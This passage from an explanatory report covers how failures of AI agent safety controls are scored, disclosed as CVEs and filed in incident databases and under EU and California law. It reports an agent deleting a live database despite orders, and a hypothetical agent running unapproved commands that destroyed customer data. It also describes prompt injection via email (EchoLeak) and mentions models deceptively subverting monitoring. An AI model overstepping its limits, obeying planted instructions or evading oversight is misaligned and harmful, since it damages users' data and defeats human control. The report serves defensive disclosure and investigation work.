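| Memory | 0.5 | It remembers the current session |
| Changing identity | 0 | It uses one fixed account |
| Work with other agents | 0 | It works alone |
| Self-modification | 1 | It can write and run code |

The sum is 6, so the uplift is 3.2 × 0.6 × 0.97 = 1.86. If the company has no effective mitigations, this raises the score from 6.8 to 8.7 and the severity from medium to high. The higher rating seems fair for an agent that holds a cloud key and reads email from strangers.

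The ratings require new judgement calls, though. OWASP's rubric does not make clear whether to rate an agent as its developers designed it or as it behaves once the control has failed. PraisonAI's designers meant a human to approve each risky action, so rating the design would make autonomy 0 and the score 8.4. Rating the agent's behaviour after the failure makes more sense for a broken approval gate, because the flaw is that the agent can act without human approval.

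The formula also gives all ten factors equal weight. OWASP lists the factors that matter most for each type of risk, such as autonomy, tools and language for tool misuse, but the formula does not use this list. A faulty approval check therefore scores higher in an agent with long-term memory, even if the fault has nothing to do with memory.

OWASP calls the CVSS score a "baseline risk floor", but the mitigation factor reduces the whole sum, so the final score can fall below the CVSS score. With strong mitigations, the approval cache would score 5.8, one point below its CVSS score.

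OWASP has not validated the AIVSS weights against real incidents. It describes the 0.67 limit on mitigation as a provisional value that the project's designers agreed on, and plans to adjust it once organizations report how well their protections work. CVSS also rests on expert opinion, but FIRST collected systematic comparisons before setting the scores in version 4.0. OWASP warns against averaging AIVSS scores or treating small differences within a band as meaningful, and it is working on an agent-specific version of SSVC to use alongside the scores. For now, an organization that uses AIVSS should keep the ten ratings with the score, since they describe the agent's powers more usefully than the final number.

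## Reporting the flaw and publishing it

The usual way to report a flaw is coordinated disclosure, in which the finder tells the supplier privately and the two agree on when to publish it. The CVE Program does not require any particular disclosure policy, so finders and suppliers make most of these arrangements themselves.

### Finding the supplier and its CNA

An agent product may combine one company's model, another's framework and tools from several more. If an approval gate fails, the framework's maker usually has to fix it, whichever model was running. In *Coordinated Disclosure for AI*, Cattell and Ghosh (2024) similarly advise that a traditional security flaw in a component of a machine-learning system should be reported to the CNA for that component.

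The CVE Program publishes a list of its partners, with each CNA's scope and public contact and a link to its disclosure policy. A finder must first contact the CNA whose scope best fits the product, which is often the supplier.

Many small agent frameworks have no CNA of their own. MITRE runs a "CNA of last resort" for such products. It prefers that the supplier request the CVE identifier, but accepts a request from the finder if the supplier is unwilling or cannot be reached. It does not act as a go-between, so the finder still has to contact the supplier and negotiate a publication date.

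It is better to request a CVE identifier before publishing an advisory. The CVE record for the flaw in PraisonAI's approval cache appeared ten weeks after GitHub's advisory. That delay may not have broken any rule, because a CNA's 72-hour deadline for publishing a record starts only when it makes an assigned identifier public. But a security team that followed only CVE records would have missed the flaw during those ten weeks.

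### What to put in the report

More than 700 people from 70 countries registered for the CVE Program's forum on AI-enabled vulnerability discovery in July 2026. Some participants said they were receiving at least ten times as many reports as before. They described triage, the work of checking and sorting reports, as the main bottleneck. Many reports were duplicates or false alarms, and some contained fabricated evidence or cited files that did not exist. Reviewers could no longer judge a report by how well it was written, since AI tools can make a mistaken finding look professional.

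Cybersecurity Dive (2026) reported that in August CISA's response team was handling 360 to 400 cases at a time. GitHub had already published more than 7,000 CVE identifiers that year. Madison Ficorilli of GitHub said flawed reports could be so convincing, and take so long to check, that maintainers might find it easier just to make the suggested fix.

A short report is therefore more likely to get attention. Speakers at the CVE Program's forum asked for only the detail a maintainer needs to understand and reproduce the problem, along with a proof of concept, a test and, if possible, a patch. For a broken agent control, the report should also quote the control's documented guarantee, name the action that got past the control and explain who could cause it.

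Finders who use a model to estimate severity should have it rate each CVSS metric separately. Erick Galinkin of NVIDIA told the forum that AI-assisted reports often exaggerate severity, and that rating each metric may work better than asking the model directly for a score.

### How often does the attack work?

A supplier who tries an attack once and sees it fail may close the report even though the attack is real. If planted text takes over an agent in 30% of runs, all three of a supplier's attempts will fail about a third of the time (0.7³ ≈ 0.34).

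The best way to keep a supplier from dismissing a flaw as a random model error is to test the control separately from the model. In PraisonAI, the model might or might not follow planted text, but after one approval the framework's approval cache let every later shell command through. A finder can demonstrate that fault with a fixed tool call and no model. How often the attack succeeds then matters only for judging how serious the flaw is.

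For the part that varies between runs, the report should give the number of runs (including failed ones) and the number of successes, and define what counted as a success. The supplier also needs the model version, the settings, the test dates and the results of the same task without the planted text.

A percentage alone can mislead. Six successes in 20 runs is 30%, but the 95% confidence interval is about 15% to 52%. The supplier needs similar care when testing a repair, because a true rate of almost 14% could still produce no successes in 20 runs.

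No single success rate separates a flaw from an ordinary mistake. Cattell and Ghosh argue that people expect machine-learning systems to make errors, so a supplier learns very little from a report that a spam filter missed one email, and much more from a report of a repeatable way around the filter. They also recognize that some failures are unacceptable even if they happen only once.

An attack on an agent can be serious even if it rarely succeeds, because the attacker can often try again. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, an attacker who makes 300 attempts has about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. Whoever reports the flaw should therefore state whether anything limits the number of attempts.

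### Agreeing a date and publishing

Disclosure policies usually include an embargo, a period in which the finder stays silent while the supplier prepares a fix. OpenAI aims to acknowledge a report within three business days and asks the finder not to share details while it works on a solution. It discusses a disclosure timeline only once it has a fix or sufficient mitigation, and its CVE policy sets no maximum length for the embargo. Finders who don't want to wait indefinitely should propose a disclosure date in their first message, and many researchers allow 90 days.

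A CNA can reserve an identifier during the embargo. OpenAI often does so once it has confirmed the issue, and gives the number to the finder. The number stays private until disclosure. If nobody ever publishes the flaw, the CVE Program's rules require the CNA to reject the identifier.

The public source that a CVE record links to has to appear before the record or at the same time. The finder's own article can be that source if the supplier has not written an advisory. After the CNA makes the identifier public, it should publish the full record within 24 hours and must do so within 72.

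Some suppliers accept reports only through a bug bounty, a scheme that pays people for reporting flaws and may forbid them to discuss what they found. Since August 2026, rule 3.2.4.2 has required every CNA to offer a way to request an identifier without terms that restrict its assignment or publication. A CNA that doesn't offer one loses its right to decide first, and the finder can go to another CNA.

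### First refusal, and what happens when a supplier declines

The supplier has the right to decide first, which the CVE Program calls the "right of first refusal". If the supplier's CNA declines, the next step depends on whether the flaw is already public. If it is, a Root, an organization that oversees a group of CNAs, handles the refusal.

| What the CNA does | Flaw already public | Flaw not yet public |
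|---|---|---|
| Says there is no vulnerability | The Root decides whether there is one | The finder must use the dispute process |
| Agrees there is a vulnerability but won't assign an identifier | The Root makes its own determination and, if it agrees, directs another CNA to assign one | A finder that is a CNA with the right scope may assign one; any finder may ask a CNA of last resort |
| Does not reply | The Root decides after 72 hours | No fixed deadline, though the CNA must respond "in a timely manner" |

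If the Root determines that a vulnerability exists, it must have another CNA assign an identifier within 72 hours of learning about the refusal. A public flaw could therefore get an identifier within about six days of the first request, even if the supplier never replies.

In practice, finders may wait more than three days after their first email to get an identifier. At a meeting on 7 January 2026, the CVE Board heard that the 72 hours expected for assignment were meant to start only after someone had determined that a vulnerability existed. The current rule does not include this condition, and one of its triggers is the CNA's failure to reply.

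The deadlines in the table also give finders a reason to publish early. A finder who keeps a flaw private, as coordinated disclosure requires, has no deadline to enforce against a CNA that doesn't respond, while one who publishes it gets a 72-hour limit. Publishing early just to trigger that limit would put users at risk, so a finder should first complain to the Root. Red Hat, which is a Root, lists slow responses and refusal to assign an identifier among the grounds for an appeal.

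According to MITRE, disputes are common when a CNA has a "bug bar", a minimum level of risk for assigning an identifier. OpenAI's policy of assigning identifiers only for "important security issues" appears to set such a bar. If MITRE takes over a disputed case, it gives the request no priority over others in its queue.

If a supplier still objects after another CNA has published the record, the record can carry a "disputed" tag with an explanation. CVE Board members have disagreed about how to handle records that stay disputed permanently. Some suggested that a group with several perspectives should make a final decision, while others thought it more useful to show both sides. For agent controls, showing both sides clearly helps users see that the supplier considers the behaviour intended and does not plan to change it.

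### When the supplier says it is intended

Agents are meant to run commands and change files, so a supplier can often argue that a reported action is intended behavior. It may also say that the user accepted the risk by installing a tool, trusting a folder or turning off approval prompts.

A dispute of this kind arose in 2026 over Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Francesco Cipollone of Phoenix Security confirmed three command injection flaws in Claude Code's default configuration. According to flyingpenguin's *Anthropic All Thumbs in Attack on the Security Industry*, a hostile commentary, Anthropic closed the report as "Informative". On bug-bounty platforms, this label usually means a report is useful but needs no immediate fix. The flaws still have CVE identifiers, beginning with CVE-2026-35020.

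The commentary accuses Anthropic of playing down flaws in its own product while publicizing those it finds in other people's products. The usual argument for closing a report of such a flaw is that the attacker must already control something on the user's machine, such as a setting, and so gains nothing new. This argument is good if only the user can change the setting, but it fails if a downloaded project or text planted in a web page can change it, because the user never accepted that risk.

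Anthropic accepts some reports about Claude Code's controls. In August 2025 it disclosed CVE-2025-54795, a command-parsing error that allowed some commands to run without the confirmation prompt.

Minutes from the CVE Board describe another refusal without naming the organizations. A supplier's CNA did not at first regard a reported issue as a vulnerability. A second CNA disputed this on the researcher's behalf, MITRE put the two in contact, and the second CNA eventually published the record. Board members had some sympathy for both sides, because existing guidance did not always make clear what counted as a vulnerability and researchers could not see how suppliers reached their decisions.

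Finders can prepare for this objection by stating exactly what the user agreed to. For example, a PraisonAI user who approved one command accepted the risk of that command, but not of every later one. The supplier's wording is the best evidence of this, so the report should include copies of the prompt and the relevant documentation page in case either changes.

### Silent fixes and shared flaws

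Cattell and Ghosh point out that users of a hosted model usually cannot see which version they are using, and that nobody can reproduce a problem after the supplier has fixed it. Anyone who finds a flaw in a hosted agent should therefore save the session identifiers, times, prompts and tool calls before reporting it, as evidence that the flaw existed.

For a flaw that is already public, OpenAI's policy on server-side issues might count as a refusal documented in advance. Under the CVE Program's rules, such a refusal would send the decision to the Root. But OpenAI qualifies its policy with "generally", so the finder should still ask OpenAI first.

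When several frameworks share a flaw, it may not be obvious who should assign its identifier. If the cause is a library they all use and the library's supplier is a CNA, the supplier gets the first chance to assign one. A framework maker that is a CNA must notify the library's supplier and let it decide. If several CNAs could each claim the flaw, the rules recommend that they work together, and the lowest-level organization that oversees all of them settles any disagreement.

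These rules help less when each framework has made the same mistake in its own code, or when nobody maintains the library. Daniel Larson of CISA told the CVE Program's forum that AI tools were finding flaws in dependencies and abandoned projects where it could be unclear who was responsible for the CVE.

When a flaw affects several suppliers, the finder has to coordinate with all of them, and the embargo fails if any one of them discloses the flaw early. An open-source project that publishes its fix too soon, for example, may reveal the flaw in the other suppliers' products. A finder who can't manage this alone can ask a coordinator such as the CERT Coordination Center for help.

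### Which reports to AI companies lead to a public record?

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all distinguish security bugs from problems with what a model says. A broken agent control can look like either, and the choice of category affects whether the public hears about it.

OpenAI classifies a technical flaw as a security vulnerability if it could compromise the company's systems, distributed software or data. It sends jailbreaks and policy bypasses to separate safety channels, which its CVE policy does not cover. The policy also covers only flaws found outside OpenAI's usual internal security processes, so a broken control that OpenAI's own staff find may not get a CVE. A flaw is most likely to get a public record if it is exploitable and in software that users install.

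Outside researchers who find a flaw in Anthropic's products should generally use its Responsible Disclosure Policy. The similarly named *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* covers flaws that Anthropic finds in other people's software. Anthropic has also run separate bounties for universal jailbreaks, which work across many topics.

Google started a reward programme for flaws in its AI products in October 2025. It treated "rogue actions", which are attacks that make an AI product change a victim's account or data, as security bugs. This definition suits agents because it depends on what the product did, not on whether the cause was in the model or the code. Google asked people to report jailbreaks and other content problems through the product's feedback tools.

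Google has also gone further than OpenAI on hosted services. In November 2024, Google Cloud said it would assign CVEs to critical flaws in its services even when customers had no patch to install, though less severe flaws can still go unrecorded.

At any of the three companies, a report that "the model obeyed a malicious web page" will probably go to the safety team. The reporter has a better chance of getting a CVE for the same failure by writing, if it is true, that the approval gate let an outsider run a command.

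### Proposals for flaws outside security

Many agent failures, such as deleting the wrong folder with no attacker involved, fall outside the scope of the CVE system. Cattell and Ghosh proposed a parallel process called "coordinated flaw disclosure" for problems in AI systems that may not be security vulnerabilities.

Their main concern is who decides whether a report is valid. A supplier can reject a report by saying the error falls within the model's normal rate, and outsiders often cannot check this. But a finder can also make a good system look bad by selecting its worst answers. They therefore want an adjudication process that uses the model card as its standard. This is a document in which a supplier describes what a model is for and how well it performs.

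The proposal suits cases where an agent fails to do what its supplier clearly promised. If the supplier states in the card that the agent stops when told to, the adjudicator can test that claim. The proposal works less well if the card is vague, because the adjudicator then has little to hold the supplier to. Suppliers would have the same reason to be vague as they once had under the CVE rule on monitors.

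*To Err is AI* (McGregor et al., 2024) describes a trial of this approach in August 2024, in which 495 hackers tested OLMo, an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI. A panel from OLMo's safety programme judged their reports and paid the hackers who showed that the model's documentation needed to change. An open model is an easy case, however, because testers can keep using the same version after the developer releases a new one.

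*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) proposes three changes. Researchers would report flaws on a standard form and follow agreed rules of conduct. AI companies would accept reports on a wide range of flaws and promise not to take legal action against researchers who follow the rules. Shared infrastructure would send each report to every company the flaw might affect. This infrastructure would help most when several agent frameworks share a flaw, because the finder currently has to work out whom to tell.

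### AI companies as researcher CNAs

AI companies are also becoming major finders of flaws. In April 2026, Lindsey Cerkovnik of CISA said that companies like OpenAI and Anthropic "should be better represented" in the CVE Program, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA* (2026). Cybersecurity Dive reports that by August both had temporary CNA status under a pilot, which let them assign CVE identifiers to flaws their models found in certain software.

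The CVE Program's *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot* starts with a six-month evaluation period. It requires a human to validate each finding and the participating company to provide reproducible evidence. The company must also tell the supplier before publishing and include a proposed fix or mitigation where feasible.

The companies may not assign identifiers for products whose supplier is already a CNA. If a product's security policy names a different CNA, they must normally work with that one. They must tell any other supplier that it can choose its own CNA, and they may assign an identifier after 72 hours if nobody else has.

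The pilot's detailed rules mainly concern flaws that the companies find with AI in other suppliers' software, although one sentence in its terms refers to research on "frontier labs' products". The pilot gives no new reporting route to someone who finds a broken control in ChatGPT or Claude Code. It could affect small agent frameworks without a CNA if one of the companies uses its model to find a flaw in them.

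By 2 November 2026, Anthropic had reported 5,087 vulnerabilities to 680 open-source projects and knew of patches for 629 of the vulnerabilities, about one in eight (Anthropic, 2026). Some of the reports may have been too recent for a patch. According to *AI-found bugs are expected to rise* (Zorz, 2026), OpenAI's five-stage plan for flaws found with AI lets a project's maintainers decide who learns of a flaw first.

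In August the CVE Board reaffirmed that the pilot operates within the existing CNA rules. It also asked a small group to review how the CVE Program handles duplicate findings and credit. These issues matter to independent finders, who may spend weeks on a flaw and then learn that an AI company reported it first.

### The EU's duty to report exploited flaws

Coordinated disclosure is mostly voluntary, but the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, as adopted in 2024, requires manufacturers of software and connected devices to report vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting. This duty applies from 11 September 2026. Most of the Act's other requirements, including a coordinated disclosure policy, apply from 11 December 2027.

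A manufacturer that learns of active exploitation must send an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72 hours. It must send a final report within 14 days after a fix or other remedy becomes available. The reports go through a single platform to a national response team and to ENISA.

A flaw is "actively exploited" when there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used it on a system without the owner's permission. This excludes a researcher's proof of concept and cases where an agent exceeds its limits with no attacker involved. The Act has a separate duty to report severe incidents affecting a product's security, while duties to report AI incidents come from other laws.

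The Act generally does not cover open-source software, including agent frameworks, supplied outside any commercial activity, although a company that builds such a framework into a product it sells is responsible for that product. The Act covers remote services only as part of a product, so it may not cover an agent that customers use purely as an online service.

A report under the Act does not create a CVE record, because it goes to the authorities, not the public. But the manufacturer must also tell affected users about the exploited flaw and, where necessary, what they can do about it. If attackers have exploited a broken approval gate in a product the Act covers, the manufacturer must therefore tell affected users even if it has fixed the gate.

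## Filing the failure as an AI incident

Most AI incident databases organize entries around events, so someone reporting a failed control has to identify what the agent did after it failed. None of the five general repositories covered here requires an entry to name the failed control or give a CVE identifier. Whoever files the incident should include both in the description, because readers may otherwise be unable to connect the event to the flaw behind it.

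There was still no consensus definition of an AI incident in July 2025, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), which counts near misses as incidents.

### The AI Incident Database

The AI Incident Database (AIID) is the first place to file, because anyone can submit a report and human editors review each submission. The CVE programme was one of the AIID's inspirations, according to *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024).

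*Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) sets out the current rules, dated 1 October. It defines an incident as an "alleged harm or near harm event" in which an AI system is implicated. Editors look for a specific event, an identifiable AI system, a causal link, harm or credible near harm, and adequate evidence. To test causation, they ask whether the same harm would probably have happened without the system.

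If an agent deletes a company's files after its approval gate fails, the event meets these criteria for an incident. A researcher's report of a flaw in the same gate usually involves no harm from exploitation, so editors class it as an "issue", a separate category for hazards and potential harms. *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022) describes a backlog of such reports that built up because they did not meet the incident criteria.

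The rule on near harm works badly for agents with several layers of controls, because it can exclude failures that anyone studying those controls would want to know about. A near-harm event is one that could readily have caused harm if something independent of the system had not prevented it. A built-in safeguard that worked as designed does not usually count. Suppose an agent skips its approval gate and starts to delete a database. If an engineer notices and cuts the connection, the event is near harm. If the agent's own sandbox blocks the deletion, it probably is not, even though the approval gate failed in the same way.

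An attempted attack can also count as near harm if it put a real target in danger and a failed step or outside intervention stopped it. Blocked probes and proofs of concept generally don't count.

Every submission needs a public source, so the database can't be used for confidential reports. The form has fields for the source's web address, title, author, publication date and full text. A company that wants its own failure recorded has to publish an account first, and the guide lists company disclosures among the preferred sources.

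For each incident, editors enter a title, a date, a description of about 500 characters, and the developer, deployer, harmed parties and systems involved. The systems field takes product and model names. The guide has no instruction to record versions, though it includes a warning to researchers that a product can change substantially while keeping its name.

Editors use the tag "AI agent systems" only when there is evidence that the system took consequential steps through tools or delegated authority. A supplier's use of the word "agent" is not enough, so a report should state what the agent did and what access it had.

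### The other general repositories

The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM) takes its entries from the news. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news service processes over 150,000 articles a day and groups them into events. Language models then sort about 1,000 AI-related events a day into incidents, hazards and unrelated events. The OECD gives two figures for how many incidents and hazards remain each day, about 10 and about 30.

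AIM accepts hazards, so a broken approval gate could appear there before it has harmed anyone, but only if journalists write about it. AIM adds articles to an event for up to four days, and a language model writes the summary when the event enters the database. A supplier's technical explanation often takes longer than four days, so the failed control may never appear in the entry.

The OECD has long planned to let people submit incidents directly, but it was still developing the process in September 2025. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) sets out the format that submissions would follow. It draws on four existing sources and reduces 88 possible criteria to 29, seven of which are mandatory.

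The European standards body ETSI drew on that work to define a standard incident record. Its *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); AI Incident Reporting; Part 2* (2026) has fields for the AI product, its level of autonomy and the action taken, but none labelled for a CVE or a failed control. ETSI covers security information in a separate part of the standard.

The AIAAIC Repository covers incidents and controversies involving AI, algorithms and automation. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) quotes its definition, which includes a public event that "causes or potentially causes harm". The repository accepts public submissions, and its staff select the entries by hand.

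The MIT AI Incident Tracker adds its own labels to AIID incidents, so a failure enters the tracker through the AIID.

AVID, the AI Vulnerability Database, collects flaws, so it is closer in purpose to the CVE list. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) still groups it with the AIID and AIM as databases that depend on public or voluntary information. The paper found that the incident data in all three lacked the activity logs, system details and tool information needed to work out why an agent failed.

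The table compares these five repositories with the Agent Incident Registry, a newer catalogue devoted to agents. A fact marked "Not required" may still appear in an entry's text.

| Repository | Is harm required? | Are hazards accepted? | Product version | Failed control | CVE field |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIID | Harm or near harm | Yes, as "issues" | Not required | Not required | None |
| OECD AIM | No, but news coverage is | Yes | Not required | Not required | None listed |
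| AIAAIC | No, potential harm is enough | Yes | Not required | Not required | None listed |
| AVID | No | Yes | Not systematic | Not systematic | Unclear |
| MIT AI Incident Tracker | As for AIID incidents | No | Not required | Not required | None listed |
| Agent Incident Registry | No | Yes, if someone has demonstrated the flaw | No field described | Yes, but usually "unknown" | Optional link |

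### The Agent Incident Registry

*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) describes a catalogue built because general databases did not consistently record how agents fail. The catalogue holds 487 records of events that became public between 2022 and 5 September 2026.

The team searched 17 kinds of source, including incident databases, CVE records, suppliers' disclosures, academic papers and court documents. They found 602 candidates and merged 115 duplicates. Each record needed a working link and a supporting word-for-word quotation. The team left another 52 leads out of the catalogue because they could not retrieve a source for them.

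The schema separates facts that other databases often combine:

- *How the event became public:* an attack or attempt in the real world, a failure with no attacker, a disclosed vulnerability or a research demonstration
- *Whether anyone suffered a real consequence:* a successful demonstration on a live product does not count unless it affected a real party
- *What part the AI played:* the agent acted, someone targeted the AI, a person acted on its output, or a researcher only drew out a response
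- *How much independence the agent exercised:* one of four levels, from assistant to fully autonomous
- *What happened to the controls:* which guardrails the source describes, and whether the agent or attacker got past them

Other fields cover the type of product, the trigger, the consequences and any repair. Curators mark a fact as unknown when the source does not establish it.

Two of the records show how the registry separates real harm from demonstrated harm. In July 2025 a coding agent on the software platform Replit reportedly deleted a live database during a freeze on changes, despite repeated instructions not to change anything. The registry codes this as real harm. A month earlier, researchers showed that a crafted email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak data. That flaw, EchoLeak, has a CVE, but the registry codes it as demonstrated harm because nobody documented harm to a customer.

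| How the event became public | Records | Records with real harm |
|---|---|---|
| Real-world attack or attempt | 110 | 92 |
| Failure with no attacker | 92 | 87 |
| Disclosed vulnerability | 199 | 2 |
| Research demonstration | 86 | 3 |
| Total | 487 | 184 |

Real harm occurred in 38% of the records, but that figure mostly reflects the mix of sources. If researchers published another hundred demonstrations, the percentage would fall without agents becoming any safer. The share is 24% among the 336 records in which a generative AI agent acted. One security researcher's website supplied 75 of those 336 records, none with real harm. Without them, the share is 31%.

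The registry's figures are weak evidence that approval gates work. Only 8% of records for agents working behind an approval step involve real harm, compared with 54% for fully autonomous agents. But the approval group has only 25 records, and 23 of them are vulnerability disclosures or research demonstrations, which rarely involve harm whatever the agent's design.

The coding rules may also put some incidents with failed gates outside that group, because curators label the independence an agent actually exercised rather than the independence its supplier advertised. An agent that ran commands without asking because its gate had failed could count as semi-autonomous.

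Even when a schema has a field for the failed control, the information needed to fill it may not have been published. For 390 of the registry's 487 records, the source does not include what happened to the controls, so Kumar and colleagues leave control outcomes out of their statistics. Cases in which controls worked are also seldom reported. Developers can use the registry to find earlier cases, but not to estimate how often approval gates work.

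The registry's most useful contribution to testing is probably its 92 failures that involved no attacker. Kumar and colleagues compared the registry with InjecAgent, a set of 1,054 test cases for agents. Every test case contains instructions planted by an attacker, so a developer who relied on InjecAgent would not test for a failure like Replit's.

One curator assigned or settled the initial labels, and a second person checked all of them. The second person could see the curator's labels, so the check does not measure how often two people would independently agree. The authors disclose a conflict of interest, since their employer sells security products for agents.

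### Labels for causes and labels for harms

Sidhu and colleagues divide incident labelling schemes into those that classify why an event happened and those that classify the harm it did. For agent controls, the harm alone is a poor guide to what needs repair. A company can lose a database because the approval gate had a bug, because an employee approved the wrong command, or because a thief stole a password. All three could get the same label for damage to property, but they need different repairs.

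The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, has a widely used scheme for classifying harm. It separates tangible from intangible harm, and harm that has occurred from harm that may yet occur. MIT's domain taxonomy, which has seven domains and 24 subdomains, is also mainly about harm.

MIT's causal taxonomy records who or what caused the event, whether it was intentional, and when it happened, so a bug in an approval gate and a model's misreading of a request could get identical labels. The Goals, Methods, and Failures taxonomy is more useful because it records the technical cause and lets the labeller mark it as "known" or "potential".

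The AIID hosts several of these schemes because reasonable people may classify the same event differently, but nobody has applied any of them to the whole database. Sidhu and colleagues consider multiple labelling schemes less of a problem than multiple definitions, because the schemes answer different questions while definitions determine who must report. This seems right for agents. A report that gives both the harm and the failed control will be useful under any scheme.

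### What to save for an investigation

Ezell and colleagues divide the causes of incidents into three categories. *System factors* come from how developers built the agent, including its training, standing instructions and framework. *Contextual factors* come from the particular task, tools and information. *Cognitive errors* are visible mistakes in how the agent observed, understood, decided or acted. "Cognitive" is an analytical label here and does not imply that an agent thinks like a person.

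If an agent deleted the wrong folder while tidying a server, the system factor might be PraisonAI's approval cache, which let one consent cover every later command. A contextual factor might be an account with permission to delete anything. The cognitive error might be that the agent mistook a folder of current orders for old files. The CVE covers only the approval cache, so a company that installed the patch and changed nothing else would still have an agent with too much access.

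Investigators need evidence that rarely becomes public in order to tell these causes apart. Ezell and colleagues divide this evidence into what belongs in the incident report and what developers and deployers should keep in case investigators ask for it.

| Type of evidence | Put in the report | Keep for investigators |
|---|---|---|
| Activity logs | Redacted extracts | Complete inputs and outputs of the model and framework, including reasoning traces and timestamps |
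| System information | Exact model and system versions, links to public documentation, non-sensitive settings | Training and design details, records of changes |
| Tools | Each tool's name, version, abilities and access requirements | Every call, the tool's response, its state before and after, and any errors |

The public advisories on EchoLeak, for example, do not show whether Copilot's model failed to recognize the instructions hidden in the email or recognized them and complied. Without the logs and the details of Microsoft's fix, outsiders can't judge how much risk remains.

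This evidence may soon be deleted. In 2025, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed with some business customers to store nothing. A company whose agent has just caused damage should save its logs before starting the rest of the report.

*Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) discusses what to record when an attacker compromises an agent. Its two lead authors combined contributions from 23 experts in universities and companies. The paper is a collection of expert views, not a survey, and the contributors did not necessarily endorse all of it.

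Their list adds to the logs that Ezell and colleagues want. It includes everything the agent read from and wrote to memory, because an attacker may plant an instruction there long before the agent acts on it. It also includes messages between agents and the chain of delegation, meaning who asked which agent to act and with whose permissions.

The most useful idea for approval gates is to record both the autonomy the design allowed and the autonomy the agent exercised. If the design required consent for every shell command and the agent ran 40 commands after one click, the difference between the two entries shows that the gate failed. The experts also distinguish the tools available to the agent from the tools it used. But their list has no item for the failed control itself, so readers have to infer it.

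An attacker could deliberately cause an incident at a company that must report it, hoping that a detailed report will reveal confidential information. A compromised agent could also alter the logs. Pustozerova and colleagues therefore distinguish the evidence a company stores from the part it discloses, and want the stored copy to be tamper-resistant. For example, they list authentication tokens among the things to record, but a live token should never appear in a public report. How much to disclose remains an open question.

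### When the law requires a report

Reporting to these databases is voluntary. Separate laws in the European Union and California require certain companies to report incidents, mostly severe ones.

#### The EU AI Act

Article 73 of the EU AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. It requires providers of "high-risk" AI systems to report serious incidents to the authorities. An incident is serious if it directly or indirectly leads to one of the following:

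- death or serious harm to a person's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The provider has two days to report a disruption of critical infrastructure, 10 days to report a death and 15 days to report anything else.

Pustozerova and colleagues point out that a compromised agent does not trigger the Article 73 reporting duty unless it causes harm. A provider that finds a broken approval gate before it has caused serious harm has nothing to report. An ordinary coding agent will often fall outside the duty anyway, because the high-risk category mainly covers uses such as recruitment, education and critical infrastructure.

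The Act's reporting duty takes effect before its rules on keeping the logs that providers would need to explain an incident. Amendments known as the Digital Omnibus postponed the main requirements for high-risk systems, including the logging rules, to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others, but left the date of the reporting duty unchanged. The logging rules set a minimum retention period of six months but do not specify what to record about tool calls, memory or delegation.

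Under Article 55, providers of the most capable general-purpose models have a separate duty to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. Commitment 9 of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, explains how they can meet it. According to the Code, companies need to collect some of the relevant information in advance because they cannot reconstruct all of it after an incident. The duty covers only serious incidents, so a control that failed without causing harm would not normally qualify.

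Reports under both duties go to authorities, which have confidentiality obligations, and filing one does not create a public record. The Commission does use its forms to collect some facts that public databases leave out. According to Sidhu and colleagues, it asks for software versions, what went wrong and the likely cause.

#### California's SB 53

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models) to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

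Three of the four kinds of critical safety incident require harm: unauthorized access to a model's weights that results in death or injury, loss of control of a model that causes death or injury, and harm from a catastrophic risk. In the fourth, a model deceives its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. That behaviour is reportable before it harms anyone if it happens outside a test designed to produce it and shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

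Of these duties, only this one clearly covers some failures of safety controls that cause no harm, but it is narrow. The flaw in PraisonAI's approval cache would not qualify, because it was in ordinary code and no model deceived anyone. Most cases of an agent evading a monitor would not qualify either, because SB 53 limits "catastrophic risk" to dangers such as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

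Individual reports under SB 53 are exempt from California's public records law. From 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish an annual summary that combines and anonymizes the information. New York's RAISE Act defines a critical safety incident the same way SB 53 does.

| Duty | Who reports | Must they report a control that failed without harm? | Does the report become public? |
|---|---|---|---|
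| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | No | Not automatically |
| EU Code of Practice, Commitment 9 | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Normally no | Not automatically |
| California SB 53 | Frontier developers | Only if a model deceptively subverts controls and materially increases catastrophic risk | No, only anonymized summaries |

### A worked entry: the deleted orders

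A hypothetical online retailer runs a version of PraisonAI with the approval flaw CVE-2026-56074. On 12 May 2026 an employee asks the agent to free space on a server and approves one harmless command. The agent then runs other commands without asking for approval, and one of them deletes three days of customer orders. There is no attacker. The retailer has no recent backup and refunds 214 customers. On 2 July it publishes an account of the incident.

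The retailer is not a frontier developer and the agent is not a high-risk system, so none of the AI reporting duties applies. Data protection law might, because the orders contained personal data. The retailer can still submit its account to the AIID, where the incident entry might look like this:

| AIID field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Title | PraisonAI Agent Reportedly Deleted Online Retailer's Customer Orders After Approval Gate Failed |
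| Incident date | 12 May 2026 |
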